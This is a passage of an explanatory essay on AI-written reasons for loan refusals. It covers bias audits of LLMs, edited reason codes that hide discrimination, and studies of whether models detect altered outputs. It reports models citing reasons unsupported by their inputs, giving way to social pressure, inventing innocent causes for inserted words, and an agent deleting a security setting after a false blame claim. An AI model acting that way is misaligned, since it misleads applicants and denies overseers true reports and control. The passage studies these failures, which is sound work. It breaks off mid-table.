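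The test covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it adapted for finance called Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had 15 comparisons, one for each combination of five states and three minority groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often than the White-neighbourhood versions in all 15, the finance model in 13 and Qwen in 11. Mistral showed almost no difference, with small gaps in two. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood.

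So for at least a fifth of those New York applications, the neighbourhood information turned an approval into a refusal. None of the nine permitted codes names the neighbourhood. The model could choose "Other", or perhaps "collateral" if it took the area as a sign of the house's value. But if it gave "debt-to-income ratio", it would be citing a figure that had not stopped it from approving the same applicant elsewhere.

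Agarwal and colleagues compared the reason codes only where a model had refused both versions. The minority-neighbourhood version received significantly more codes in 14 of the 15 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for the finance model, 12 for Mistral and eight for Qwen. Mistral had treated the two versions almost equally in its decisions but had the largest gap in reasons, which an auditor who compared only refusal rates would have missed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 codes, compared with 2.56 for the White versions.

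Some of the codes are easier to defend than others:

- **Collateral.** Llama-3.1-8B cited it for 39.7% of the refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% of the White versions. The loan-to-value ratio was identical, so only a difference in resale value could justify this.
- **Credit history.** The finance model cited it for 52.6% of the refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the White versions. Even the lower figure means that nearly half of these refusals came with a reason the model had no evidence for, since it received no credit information.
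- **Incomplete application.** Qwen cited it for 78.1% of the refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 66.7% of the White versions. The applications did lack details that an underwriter would want, such as a credit score, but both versions lacked the same ones.
- **Other.** Mistral cited it for 51.3% of the refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 7.7% of the White versions, although this comparison covers fewer than 80 pairs.

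### Telling the model to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with three extra instructions. One was to make unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Another was that the neighbourhood must not influence the model's decision or its reason codes. The last gave the model the role of a fair lending examiner and described any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics as illegal. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points. The final column counts the comparisons, out of 60 across the four models, in which "Other" was significantly more common for the minority-neighbourhood version.

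| Instruction | Llama-3.1 | Finance model | Mistral | Qwen | More "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 20 |
| Comply with the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 35 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 29 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in refusals for all four models. The instruction to comply with the Act also increased the number of comparisons showing a difference in the use of "Other" from 20 to 35. Under that instruction, Qwen gave fewer codes to the Black-neighbourhood versions in Illinois than to the White ones (4.39 against 5.21), but used "Other" in a larger share of refusals (68.1% against 41.7%). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific.

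The explicit instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, which specifically covered reason codes, worked better. It roughly halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap in refusals, and the count for "Other" fell to 15. But Llama-3.1-8B now cited credit history significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in ten of its 15 comparisons, a difference it had not shown without the instruction.

"Other" is a poor reason to give an applicant because it leaves them nothing to correct or dispute. But if the decision was based on the neighbourhood, "Other" would be less misleading than "credit history". The experiment cannot show whether the models ever chose "Other" because it was less misleading.

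The size of these effects is uncertain. The applications left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with a full file. The researchers also used a different prompt format from the ones these models were trained on, which may have weakened the fairness instructions. They did not test the larger commercial models that a lender would be more likely to use.

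### What agreement with lenders' codes can show

Because the applications were real, Agarwal and colleagues could compare each model's codes with those the lender had reported. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that both the model and the lender gave, divided by the number that either gave. If the lender reported debt-to-income ratio and collateral, and the model gave both plus three others, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4.

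Without a fairness instruction, the average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Qwen scored lowest, partly because it gave 4.5 to 6 codes on average, when a lender can report only four. The other three models' codes usually matched the lender's slightly less well for the minority-neighbourhood version than for the White version, even though the lender had seen the minority-neighbourhood version. The extra codes were therefore mostly not ones the lender had used.

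A low score shows that a model is bad at reproducing lenders' reasons, but not that it misreported its own, because the two decisions may rest on different facts. If the lender refused an application over a bankruptcy that was missing from the model's input, and the model refused it over the debt ratio, both stated reasons could be accurate and the score would still be zero.

High agreement would not prove faithfulness either. Suppose a model refuses an application because of the neighbourhood, but its stated reason is "debt-to-income ratio". If the lender reported the same code, the score would be a perfect 1. A model could score well by learning which codes lenders usually give to applicants with similar figures, whatever the basis for its own decision.

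The lenders' own codes may not be fully reliable. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis of mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders gave "Other" as the reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. This is a reason not to treat the codes as the correct answers, though it does not prove that those codes were false.

### Can applicants spot a wrong decision?

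The applicant is often the only outsider who reads the reasons for a particular refusal, so it would help if explanations made mistakes easier to notice. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions and paid them for each one they judged correctly. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals:

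- The algorithm had used false data, which included a debt collection account the applicant did not have.
- The algorithm had refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone.
- The algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, and the second listed only the factors it used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

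People who saw only the list of data judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The other explanations lowered this by three to seven points, and the version with the decision rule did worst. The effect depended on the type of mistake. When the data was false, two of the more detailed explanations raised the share of people who challenged the refusal by about two points, from 92%. But when the algorithm relied too heavily on debt collection accounts, the other explanations lowered the share by six to 18 points, from 77%. When it ignored the applicant's income, they lowered the share by 11 to 20 points, from 51%.

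Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed and stop asking whether it makes sense. The detailed explanations also made participants more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, even though participants who saw them performed worse overall. With the list of data, 72% felt able to challenge one, and this rose by four to six points with the detailed explanations.

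The setting was artificial, because participants judged someone else's application and a decision counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with the researchers' own simple prediction of missed payments. More importantly for edited reasons, every explanation described the algorithm accurately, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a false reason. They might catch one that contradicts facts they know, as most did with the debt collection account. But someone with a few late payments would have little cause to question "credit history", even if it played no part in the refusal.

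A true reason can also mislead an applicant if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US. Their assets were above the limit and they already owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified them. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it could reduce their assets, apply again and be refused again. In tests with 20 language models, checking whether the stated reasons were correct was little better than chance at identifying explanations with this problem. The tests did not include loans, but an applicant who fails a lender's requirements on both debt and credit history could be in the same position.

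## What does a repair change, and when does it hide the reason?

Because a model's own reasons can be false or incomplete, editing them can make the record better or worse. For example, an invented lender uses a simple model that adds up points for risk, and it refuses applicants who score above 0. An approved reference applicant scores −1.0. Each factor adds the same number of points regardless of the others, so the factors can't interact as they did in the earlier credit examples.

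### Removing the main reason

Applicant A has a higher debt-to-income ratio than the reference applicant, a weaker credit history and a home in a poorer neighbourhood.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Reference applicant | −1.0 |
| Debt ratio | +0.5 |
| Credit history | +0.3 |
| Neighbourhood | +1.8 |
| Applicant A's score | 1.6 |

The lender's software lists the two factors that added the most points, neighbourhood and debt ratio. A check rejects neighbourhood as a reason, so the overseer deletes it and moves the next factor up. The notice now gives debt ratio and credit history as the reasons.

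Both factors counted against Applicant A, which makes this repair easier to defend than writing "collateral" for a model that ignored the property. But if Applicant A corrects both problems and applies again, the score falls only from 1.6 to 0.8, and the lender refuses again. If the lender had removed the neighbourhood's points and left both problems in place, the score would have been −0.2, an approval. The edit lowered the notice's comprehensiveness (the drop in score when its reasons are taken away) from 2.3 to 0.8.

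A notice can leave out reasons without being misleading. Suppose another applicant has four problems that each add 0.4 to the score, bringing it to 0.6. If the notice lists only two of them, correcting those two still lowers the score to −0.2, and the lender approves.

A reviewer who asks only whether each stated reason is correct would pass Applicant A's notice. Arunkumar V measured how common this problem is in systems that apply fixed rules, such as those for public benefits. In 37% of 17,859 language-model explanations that gave at least one complete and true ground for refusal, the person would still have been refused no matter how they changed the facts cited. A strong AI judge noticed these failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An overseer could ask the same question before approving an edited notice.

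Changing one factor at a time can still make a factor that matters seem irrelevant. If Applicant A's debt ratio added 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the score would be 2.3. Removing the neighbourhood's points would leave 0.5, which is still a refusal. Yet the neighbourhood alone would produce a score of 0.8 and a refusal if every other factor were at the reference applicant's level. Such overlap is common in benefit rules. In Arunkumar V's version of the US food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of circumstances that led to refusal had two or more separate reasons.

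### Three cases that turn out differently

Applicant B matches the reference applicant in everything except the debt ratio, which adds 1.4 points. The score is 0.4, so the lender refuses. A language model writes up the refusal and gives the reason as "Other". The overseer looks up the points and replaces "Other" with "debt-to-income ratio". If Applicant B brings the ratio down to the reference level, the score falls to −1.0 and the lender approves. The overseer's edit is also a reason replacement, but it makes the record more faithful.

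The overseer could not have done this safely without the points. Agarwal and colleagues found with Qwen that a model told to be fair may use "Other" more often for minority neighbourhoods. An overseer who saw "Other" next to a high debt ratio might well replace it with "debt-to-income ratio". That edit would be right for some applicants. For anyone the model would have approved in a White neighbourhood, it would look the same but repeat the problem with Applicant A's notice.

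The lender can also score Applicant A again without the neighbourhood. The new score is −0.2, so the lender approves the loan. This is a new decision with its own reasons. If Applicant A's debt ratio had added 0.9 points, the new score would have been 0.2 and the lender would have refused again, with debt ratio and credit history as the real reasons. The notice would have had the same wording as the misleading one, but this time correcting either problem would have led to approval.

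For this to work, the lender has to take the neighbourhood out of the calculation. Telling a language model to ignore it is not enough, since that instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap in refusals by only about half. A postcode or property value could also reintroduce the same information.

When a model redoes a decision, the record should show that there were two decisions. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a model its previous loan decision was wrong and instructs it to diagnose the mistake, decide again, and write to the applicant as if this were the initial evaluation. The diagnosis goes into a separate field, so a lender could keep it, but the applicant would not learn of the earlier decision. The only possible decisions are "Approved" and "Denied", so telling the model it was wrong also gives it the expected answer before it looks at the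 application again. Its new reasons may only be a justification for that answer.

Applicant C scores −0.6, so the model approves the loan. But the lender has a rule to refuse anyone whose income it cannot verify, and its staff cannot reach Applicant C's employer. The rule overrides the model, and the notice gives "unverifiable information" as the reason. The model does not use income verification, so an auditor who tested only the model would conclude that the reason was false. But the reason correctly describes the rule, which caused the refusal. If the employer confirmed the income, the rule would no longer apply and the lender would approve the loan.

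### A test for an edited reason

These cases suggest testing whether the stated reason was part of the process that produced the final decision. That process includes every model, rule or person that determined the outcome, but not an overseer who only changed the wording.

| Case | What fixed the decision | Reason in the record | Does it belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A, edited | The model, mainly because of the neighbourhood | Debt ratio and credit history | In part, but the main reason is missing |
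| Applicant B, edited | The model, because of the debt ratio | Debt ratio | Yes |
| Applicant A, scored again | The new calculation | Whatever that calculation relied on | Yes |
| Applicant C, overridden | The income rule | Unverifiable information | Yes |

Applicant A's notice shows why the test has to cover the whole list of reasons. Each reason on the list had some effect, but the list leaves out the one that had the most.

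The test is harder to apply when a person says they agree with the model. An underwriter might read Applicant A's file and say they would have refused it anyway because of the debt ratio and credit history. If the underwriter did reconsider the application, this is a new decision and the reasons may be true. But it is also easy to say this afterwards without having reconsidered, and the underwriter may even believe it. The lender could check whether the same underwriter had approved people from other neighbourhoods with similar debts and credit histories, though it might need a few hundred files to tell, since one would rarely be enough.

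US law has a similar rule for government agencies. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the decision to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to people brought to the country as children. The department's acting head had given one reason in 2017, that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor left the decision in place but added reasons, including policy ones. The Court refused to consider the new reasons. It held that an agency may explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but may not add new reasons to the old decision.

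The government objected that a new decision would be a useless formality. The Court answered that requiring one lets the public respond to an agency's reasons in time and gives people confidence that those reasons are not just convenient arguments for a lawsuit. It also said the problem was the timing of the reasons, regardless of who gave them.

In these terms, the edit for Applicant B is a fuller explanation, and rescoring Applicant A is a new decision. The original edit to Applicant A's notice attaches a new reason to an old decision. The Court's rule does not bind private lenders. Applying it also means comparing an agency's later reasons with its earlier ones, which would not reveal that an earlier reason was false.

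### When people pick an acceptable reason

Bank staff have made the same kind of replacement as the overseer in Applicant A's case. In its *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank, the CFPB found that staff handling store credit card applications from 2015 to 2021 often refused people whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially if they lived near Glendale, California, because staff associated those names with Armenian origin and with fraud. One employee who had refused such an applicant asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and the employee chose "possible credit abuse". Another employee asked how to document refusals, since staff could not tell customers that the reason was Glendale.

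Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had paid a $24.5 million penalty by the time the CFPB ended the order in October 2025.

An outsider could not have discovered this from the notices, which gave ordinary-sounding reasons. The order relies on internal messages and on a statistical comparison with similar applicants. Supervisors had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, so it was partly luck that the messages existed. If software makes the replacement, nobody has to send such a message, and an investigator would have to look for the instruction in the software.

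People can also replace the real reason without meaning to deceive. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out allegations against Earnest Operations, a student lender, which denied them. The two sides settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). According to the allegations, employees who refused an application had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the models used, such as the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, employees chose another one.

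Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but the software sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to guess why the model had refused the application, because they could not see how it had reached that result. A careful guess would tend to be plausible whether or not it matched the model's actual reason.

The missing menu items mattered because, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the college default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. An applicant who was given a different factor as the reason for refusal would have had no reason to challenge the use of the default rate.

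Two other allegations show the test's limits. Earnest had a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, before anyone assessed their credit. As with Applicant C, the true reason for such a refusal is the rule. A notice that named immigration status would be faithful even though the Attorney General considered the rule unlawful, so passing the test does not make a refusal legal. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the models, and the company had no practice for recording how they made those decisions. Without those records, an auditor could not tell whether the model or the underwriter had determined the outcome, and so could not apply the test.

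### When the stated reason really would lead to approval

Applicant A could still get the loan by reducing the debt ratio far below the reference applicant's, enough to take more than 1.6 points off the score. An applicant who acted on a notice that read "debt ratio too high" could therefore succeed. But the applicant would have been approved with the same debt ratio in a different neighbourhood, and the notice would omit this.

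*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob never tells her that the model would also have approved her first application if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations that change the fewest facts, so by his own standard he should have given her the explanation about her sex.

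Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch someone like Bob. They used a standard dataset of census records and an explainer that secretly avoided mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and the explainer's stated preference for changing few facts. The first ten explanations were all consistent with that preference, so an auditor who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Eight of the first 100 were inconsistent with it.

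Random variation makes a secret restriction even harder to detect, because the method Hinns and colleagues used can give a different explanation each time it runs. They compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one restricted run and one unrestricted run. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer facts on average, so by that measure its explanations were better. An overseer who filters out forbidden reasons could therefore point to improved quality scores.

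Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible explanations and fixed procedures because detection afterwards is so unreliable. These measures would stop an overseer from picking the most convenient reason for each applicant, but a fixed rule such as "never mention the neighbourhood" would still give every applicant like Applicant A the same misleading notice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys research on "fairwashing", the practice of giving fair-looking explanations for a model that discriminates. It reports that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations produced afterwards and do not inspect the model itself.

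### Better records from the same model

A bank with thousands of cases will probably judge its overseers by averages. An experiment at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, shows how the average record can improve while the model's own explanations do not. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, May 2026) tested one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on invented banking cases. Each condition had 300 cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk (too much exposure to one borrower or sector). The model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case and explain why.

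In one version of the experiment, the model received the bank's policy in its prompt and had to interpret it. In the other, it received the same policy, but software enforced parts of it:

- Seven rules decided clear cases before the model saw them. One declined any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag.
- An eighth rule overrode the model's answer if the file was less than 30% complete.
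- A quality check sent back arguments that were very short or repetitive. After two failed retries, the software escalated the case.
- The software generated three possible decisions before the model compared them, so the model could not leave one out.
- The software also hid the random number used in this process until the model had finished scoring.

The researchers concentrated on deferrals, because a person who takes over a deferred case needs to know what is missing. They scored each of the model's deferrals with a checklist. For example, naming one of the case's warning flags added 0.20 to the specificity score, and including a number added 0.10. A deferral counted as empty if it scored below 0.3 for either specificity or explanation. In a typical empty deferral, which scored 0.25 for specificity, the model cited "the complexity of the situation" and suggested that more information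 might help, without identifying any.

| Result | Policy in the prompt only | Policy enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Empty deferrals among those the model wrote | 27.3% | About 41% |
| Cases decided by rules | 0% | 32.7% |
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |

The share of empty deferrals fell from 27.3% to 7.4% because rules wrote more of the deferrals and the model wrote fewer. The researchers gave every rule-written deferral a perfect score without using the checklist, because the template always states the case's value, the threshold and what would change the decision. The model's own deferrals were still empty about 41% of the time. The 7.4% and 41% rates imply that rules wrote roughly four-fifths of the deferrals in this version.

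De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González report this themselves and describe the model's deferrals in the two versions as comparable. 41% is higher than 27.3%, but there were too few deferrals to tell whether the model had become worse. The overall fall was not statistically significant either, with a plausible range from a drop of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6. It was significant only in a harder condition, in which the researchers removed information from the files and the rate fell from 45.3% to 8.8%.

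The deferrals written by rules pass the test for edited reasons because the rules decided those cases and, as with Applicant C, the stated reason is true of the rule. They also help the person who takes over the case by showing exactly which value fell short. But a manager who took 7.4% as a sign of better reasoning would be wrong about the two-thirds of cases that the model still decided.

Another part of the experiment gives a reason to distrust the explanations in those cases. The researchers reversed the order of the information and softened the language about risk, but kept every number the same. In the version with software enforcement, 26% of all decisions changed. The enforced rule reads only the numbers and flags, so the changes must have come from the cases the model decided. Nearly two in five of those decisions changed. A model is unlikely to write that it declined a case because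 of the order of the fields.

The checklist would not detect this problem, because it checks for certain features in the text without testing whether they influenced the decision. A model could earn points by naming a risk score that had not affected its decision. The quality check on short and repetitive arguments has a similar weakness, since a vague sentence can be long and varied. Switching off the quality check raised the share of empty deferrals only from 7.4% to 10.9%.

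The researchers set the correct answers with rules that used the same risk scores, warning flags and completeness scores as the software. Part of the rise in correct decisions to 90.9% therefore probably reflects agreement between two similar sets of rules.

When the researchers removed information from the files, the enforced version's deferrals were at their most informative, but only 38.8% of its decisions were correct. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González conclude that a bank has to measure record quality and decision quality separately. The advice is sensible, but the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers set the correct answers before removing the information, so deferring a case because documents were missing could count as a mistake.

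### The case for repair

Leaving the output unedited also has risks. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the finance model gave insufficient cash as a reason for 35.3% of the refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 18.0% of the White versions. The model had no information about anyone's savings. A lender that sent out these reasons unchanged would tell people they were short of money when nobody had checked. An overseer who deletes such a reason prevents a false statement about the applicant.

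But that false statement may accurately describe how the model decided. It could have inferred from the neighbourhood that the applicant had little cash, and refused partly for that reason. Deleting "insufficient cash" from the notice would remove the best clue that something had gone wrong and leave the refusal in place. A reason unsupported by data is therefore grounds for scoring the application again.

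Repair also makes records more consistent. If two applicants are refused because of their debt ratios, but one notice cites "excessive obligations" and the other cites "Other", neither the lender nor a regulator can count how often debt was the reason. Standard labels fix this as long as each label stands for only one reason. If an overseer enters "debt-to-income ratio" both for applicants refused over debt and for applicants refused over their neighbourhood, the totals will look consistent, but nobody will be able to separate the two groups.

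Editing can also protect applicants by removing insulting language or another person's private details. But hiding the neighbourhood from Applicant A mainly protects the lender, because it is the fact most likely to make Applicant A complain to a regulator or ask for another review. A lender might say there is no point in mentioning the neighbourhood because the applicant cannot change it, but this is a much less convincing reason for an edit.

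Changing the decision would protect Applicant A better than only correcting the notice. The CFPB's order required Citibank to look for further discrimination and correct any it found. Corrections could include fixing inaccurate notices, compensating people and granting credit the bank had refused. For Applicant A, an accurate notice would name the neighbourhood, while a new calculation that left out the neighbourhood would lead to approval of the loan.

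## How does an AI explain an output that was rejected or altered?

Suppose the buyer in the mortgage example asks why the lender cited collateral, and an employee passes the question to the model that refused the loan. A language model's only memory of an earlier exchange is the text that the software sends back to it. That text contains the overseer's edit, so the model receives the application, a reply under its own name that reads "denied, collateral", and a request to explain. It will probably write that a loan of 90% of the house's value leaves little margin if prices fall. The figure is correct and many underwriters would agree with the reasoning, but the model could write the same sentence whether or not the loan-to-value ratio had affected the refusal.

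### Explanations follow the choice in the text

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point. A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. Yet when asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers that ranged across all ten.

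The models could keep to a secret choice when it was in the text. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When a model had picked an option at random and the pick stayed in the text, its later answers matched the pick about 99% of the time. Its explanations also followed the pick. When the text had contained both a choice and a particular reason for it from the start, the models repeated that reason.

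If the file still holds the model's original reason for refusing the loan, the model can repeat it, but the lender could read the file instead. If the overseer has overwritten the reason, the model has to construct one. A loan application gives it more to work with than a secret number does. A model that would refuse the same application for the same reason every time might well arrive at that reason again, but it would be making a new inference from the application.

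### Choice blindness in people

People also defend choices they did not make. In experiments that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose between two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking for the explanation. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. This effect, called choice blindness, is weaker for moral and political attitudes, where participants noticed between a third and half of the swaps.

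Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped, using a task that AI companies pay people to do. Fifty online participants read pairs of AI replies, picked the better one in each pair and explained some of their choices. On four of each participant's 20 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had picked a reply that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

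Not everyone who missed a swap defended the wrong reply. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by content and then checked the results. In 21% of the swapped trials, the explanation clearly drew on the substituted reply. In 34.5% it drew on the reply the participant had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. An underwriter who explains an edited file from memory could therefore give the original reasons without noticing that the file now has different ones.

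### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar experiment on fifteen language models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. The second message then took one of three forms:

- **False attribution.** It calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger.
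- **Social pressure.** It named the model's choice correctly, but called the other reply much better and asked the model to reconsider.
- **Control.** It used the same wording as the false attribution but named the correct reply.

Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In the case it missed, it had first rejected a reply as "unhelpful and repetitive". After the message credited it with choosing that reply, it described the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

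Social pressure made models give up their choices far more often. The median rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. The other two models' results were unusable because a coding error had mixed social pressure with false attribution. Most of the thirteen could tell what they had chosen, so they were giving way to the user's opinion.

Wu then told the models to give only a letter as their first answer, without reasons, and repeated the false attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the fifteen models accepted significantly more false attributions. Six still caught almost all of them, and one did better than before. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the message with their earlier explanation, while others could return to the two replies and work out which one they had preferred.

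A reason code is more like a single letter than a paragraph of reasons, so the letter-only results are more relevant to a lender. Even those results probably overstate how well a model would notice an edit, because in every trial the model's real answer stayed in the conversation, and the model could catch the false statement by rereading that answer. An overseer who changes the stored reply removes that evidence.

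### When the model's own words have changed

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even, replaced its correct stored answer with the wrong one, and let it answer again. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time when shown that instead. It was therefore checking the question as well as the earlier reply. But that question has one obvious answer, whereas the buyer's application would support either "collateral" or "debt-to-income ratio".

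On a harder task, questions about the latitudes of cities, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its earlier answer, compared with 32.5% when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. A lender that wants a second opinion on an application would therefore get a less biased one by hiding the first answer or attributing it to another system, but this would not explain the first answer.

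*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing every "the" in their replies with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while they were still writing. The models remarked on the odd word unprompted in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. They stated that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall. More often, they invented an innocent cause. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" when it had meant to say "That's all!", and another blamed a typing mistake in the user's question.

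The changes did affect all 19 models internally. The words after a replacement were less predictable to each model than the words of an unaltered reply, so a model can react to a change without being able to report it. These were small and medium-sized models, and repeated nonsense words disrupted most of the replies. A single "collateral" in the right place would disrupt a reply much less and would probably be harder to notice.

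### Asking whether the model meant it

The best evidence that models can check whether they meant what they wrote comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for that word to the model's activity at an earlier point in the text, the model tended to say the word was intentional. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on whether its earlier internal activity fitted the word.

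This kind of check could catch "scarf" but might miss "collateral". A mortgage application with a 90% loan-to-value ratio could easily lead a model to expect that code, even if it had been about to give another.

Later work suggests that many models rely on cruder signals. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests, began each reply with text that complied, and let the models write the rest. They then asked Lindsey's question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the inserted text had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average.

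The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. Yet one of the three, Qwen3-14B, had disowned most of the altered replies when asked if it meant them. A lender could get conflicting answers about the same edit, depending on which question it asked.

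When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or policy, or said they had not intended it. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the internal direction that six of the models use to refuse harmful requests, those models claimed altered and unaltered replies as their own at almost the same rate. When the inserted text was harmless, two Qwen models showed almost no difference even before the removal, but two Gemma models still showed one. So some models say "I didn't mean that" mainly in reaction to harmful content, and would have no such reason to disown a harmless word like "collateral".

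Larger commercial models do better, but not consistently. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, for which each model's answers were stable. They inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether all its earlier words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing an unaltered reply. Their other results imply that the 9% was for a complete earlier reply, the case most like an edited decision. With the strongest prompting, the model detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so it can recognize inserted text, but an ordinary question may not be enough to make it do so.

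In 28% of cases where the researchers had invented a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. If a lender's model goes back to citing the neighbourhood when explaining a refusal for "collateral", the lender should take that as a sign of an edit, but the lender learns very little if the model doesn't do this.

Style was an important clue in these experiments, and a one-word code has almost no style. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing them changed the results. In some coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful attempts. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, only these two Claude models ever mentioned the replacement.

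Researchers often give the model a strong hint that some of its output may not be its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the prompt gives a 50% probability that researchers wrote the beginning of the reply and lists signs to look for. A loan applicant who asks why the lender refused them gives the model no such warning.

### Telling the model to try again

Regeneration adds another difficulty because the request suggests that the model made a mistake. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied what happens when that suggestion is false. They built 365 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work. In each task, the agent started with correct work, either its own or inherited, and then received a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't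 access the fact that would settle whether the claim was true. The right response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that deleting the certificate setting would take the site off its secure connection. It deleted the setting anyway. Across 14 recent models, the runs ended as follows:

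| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Kept the work and cited the evidence for it | 55.2% |
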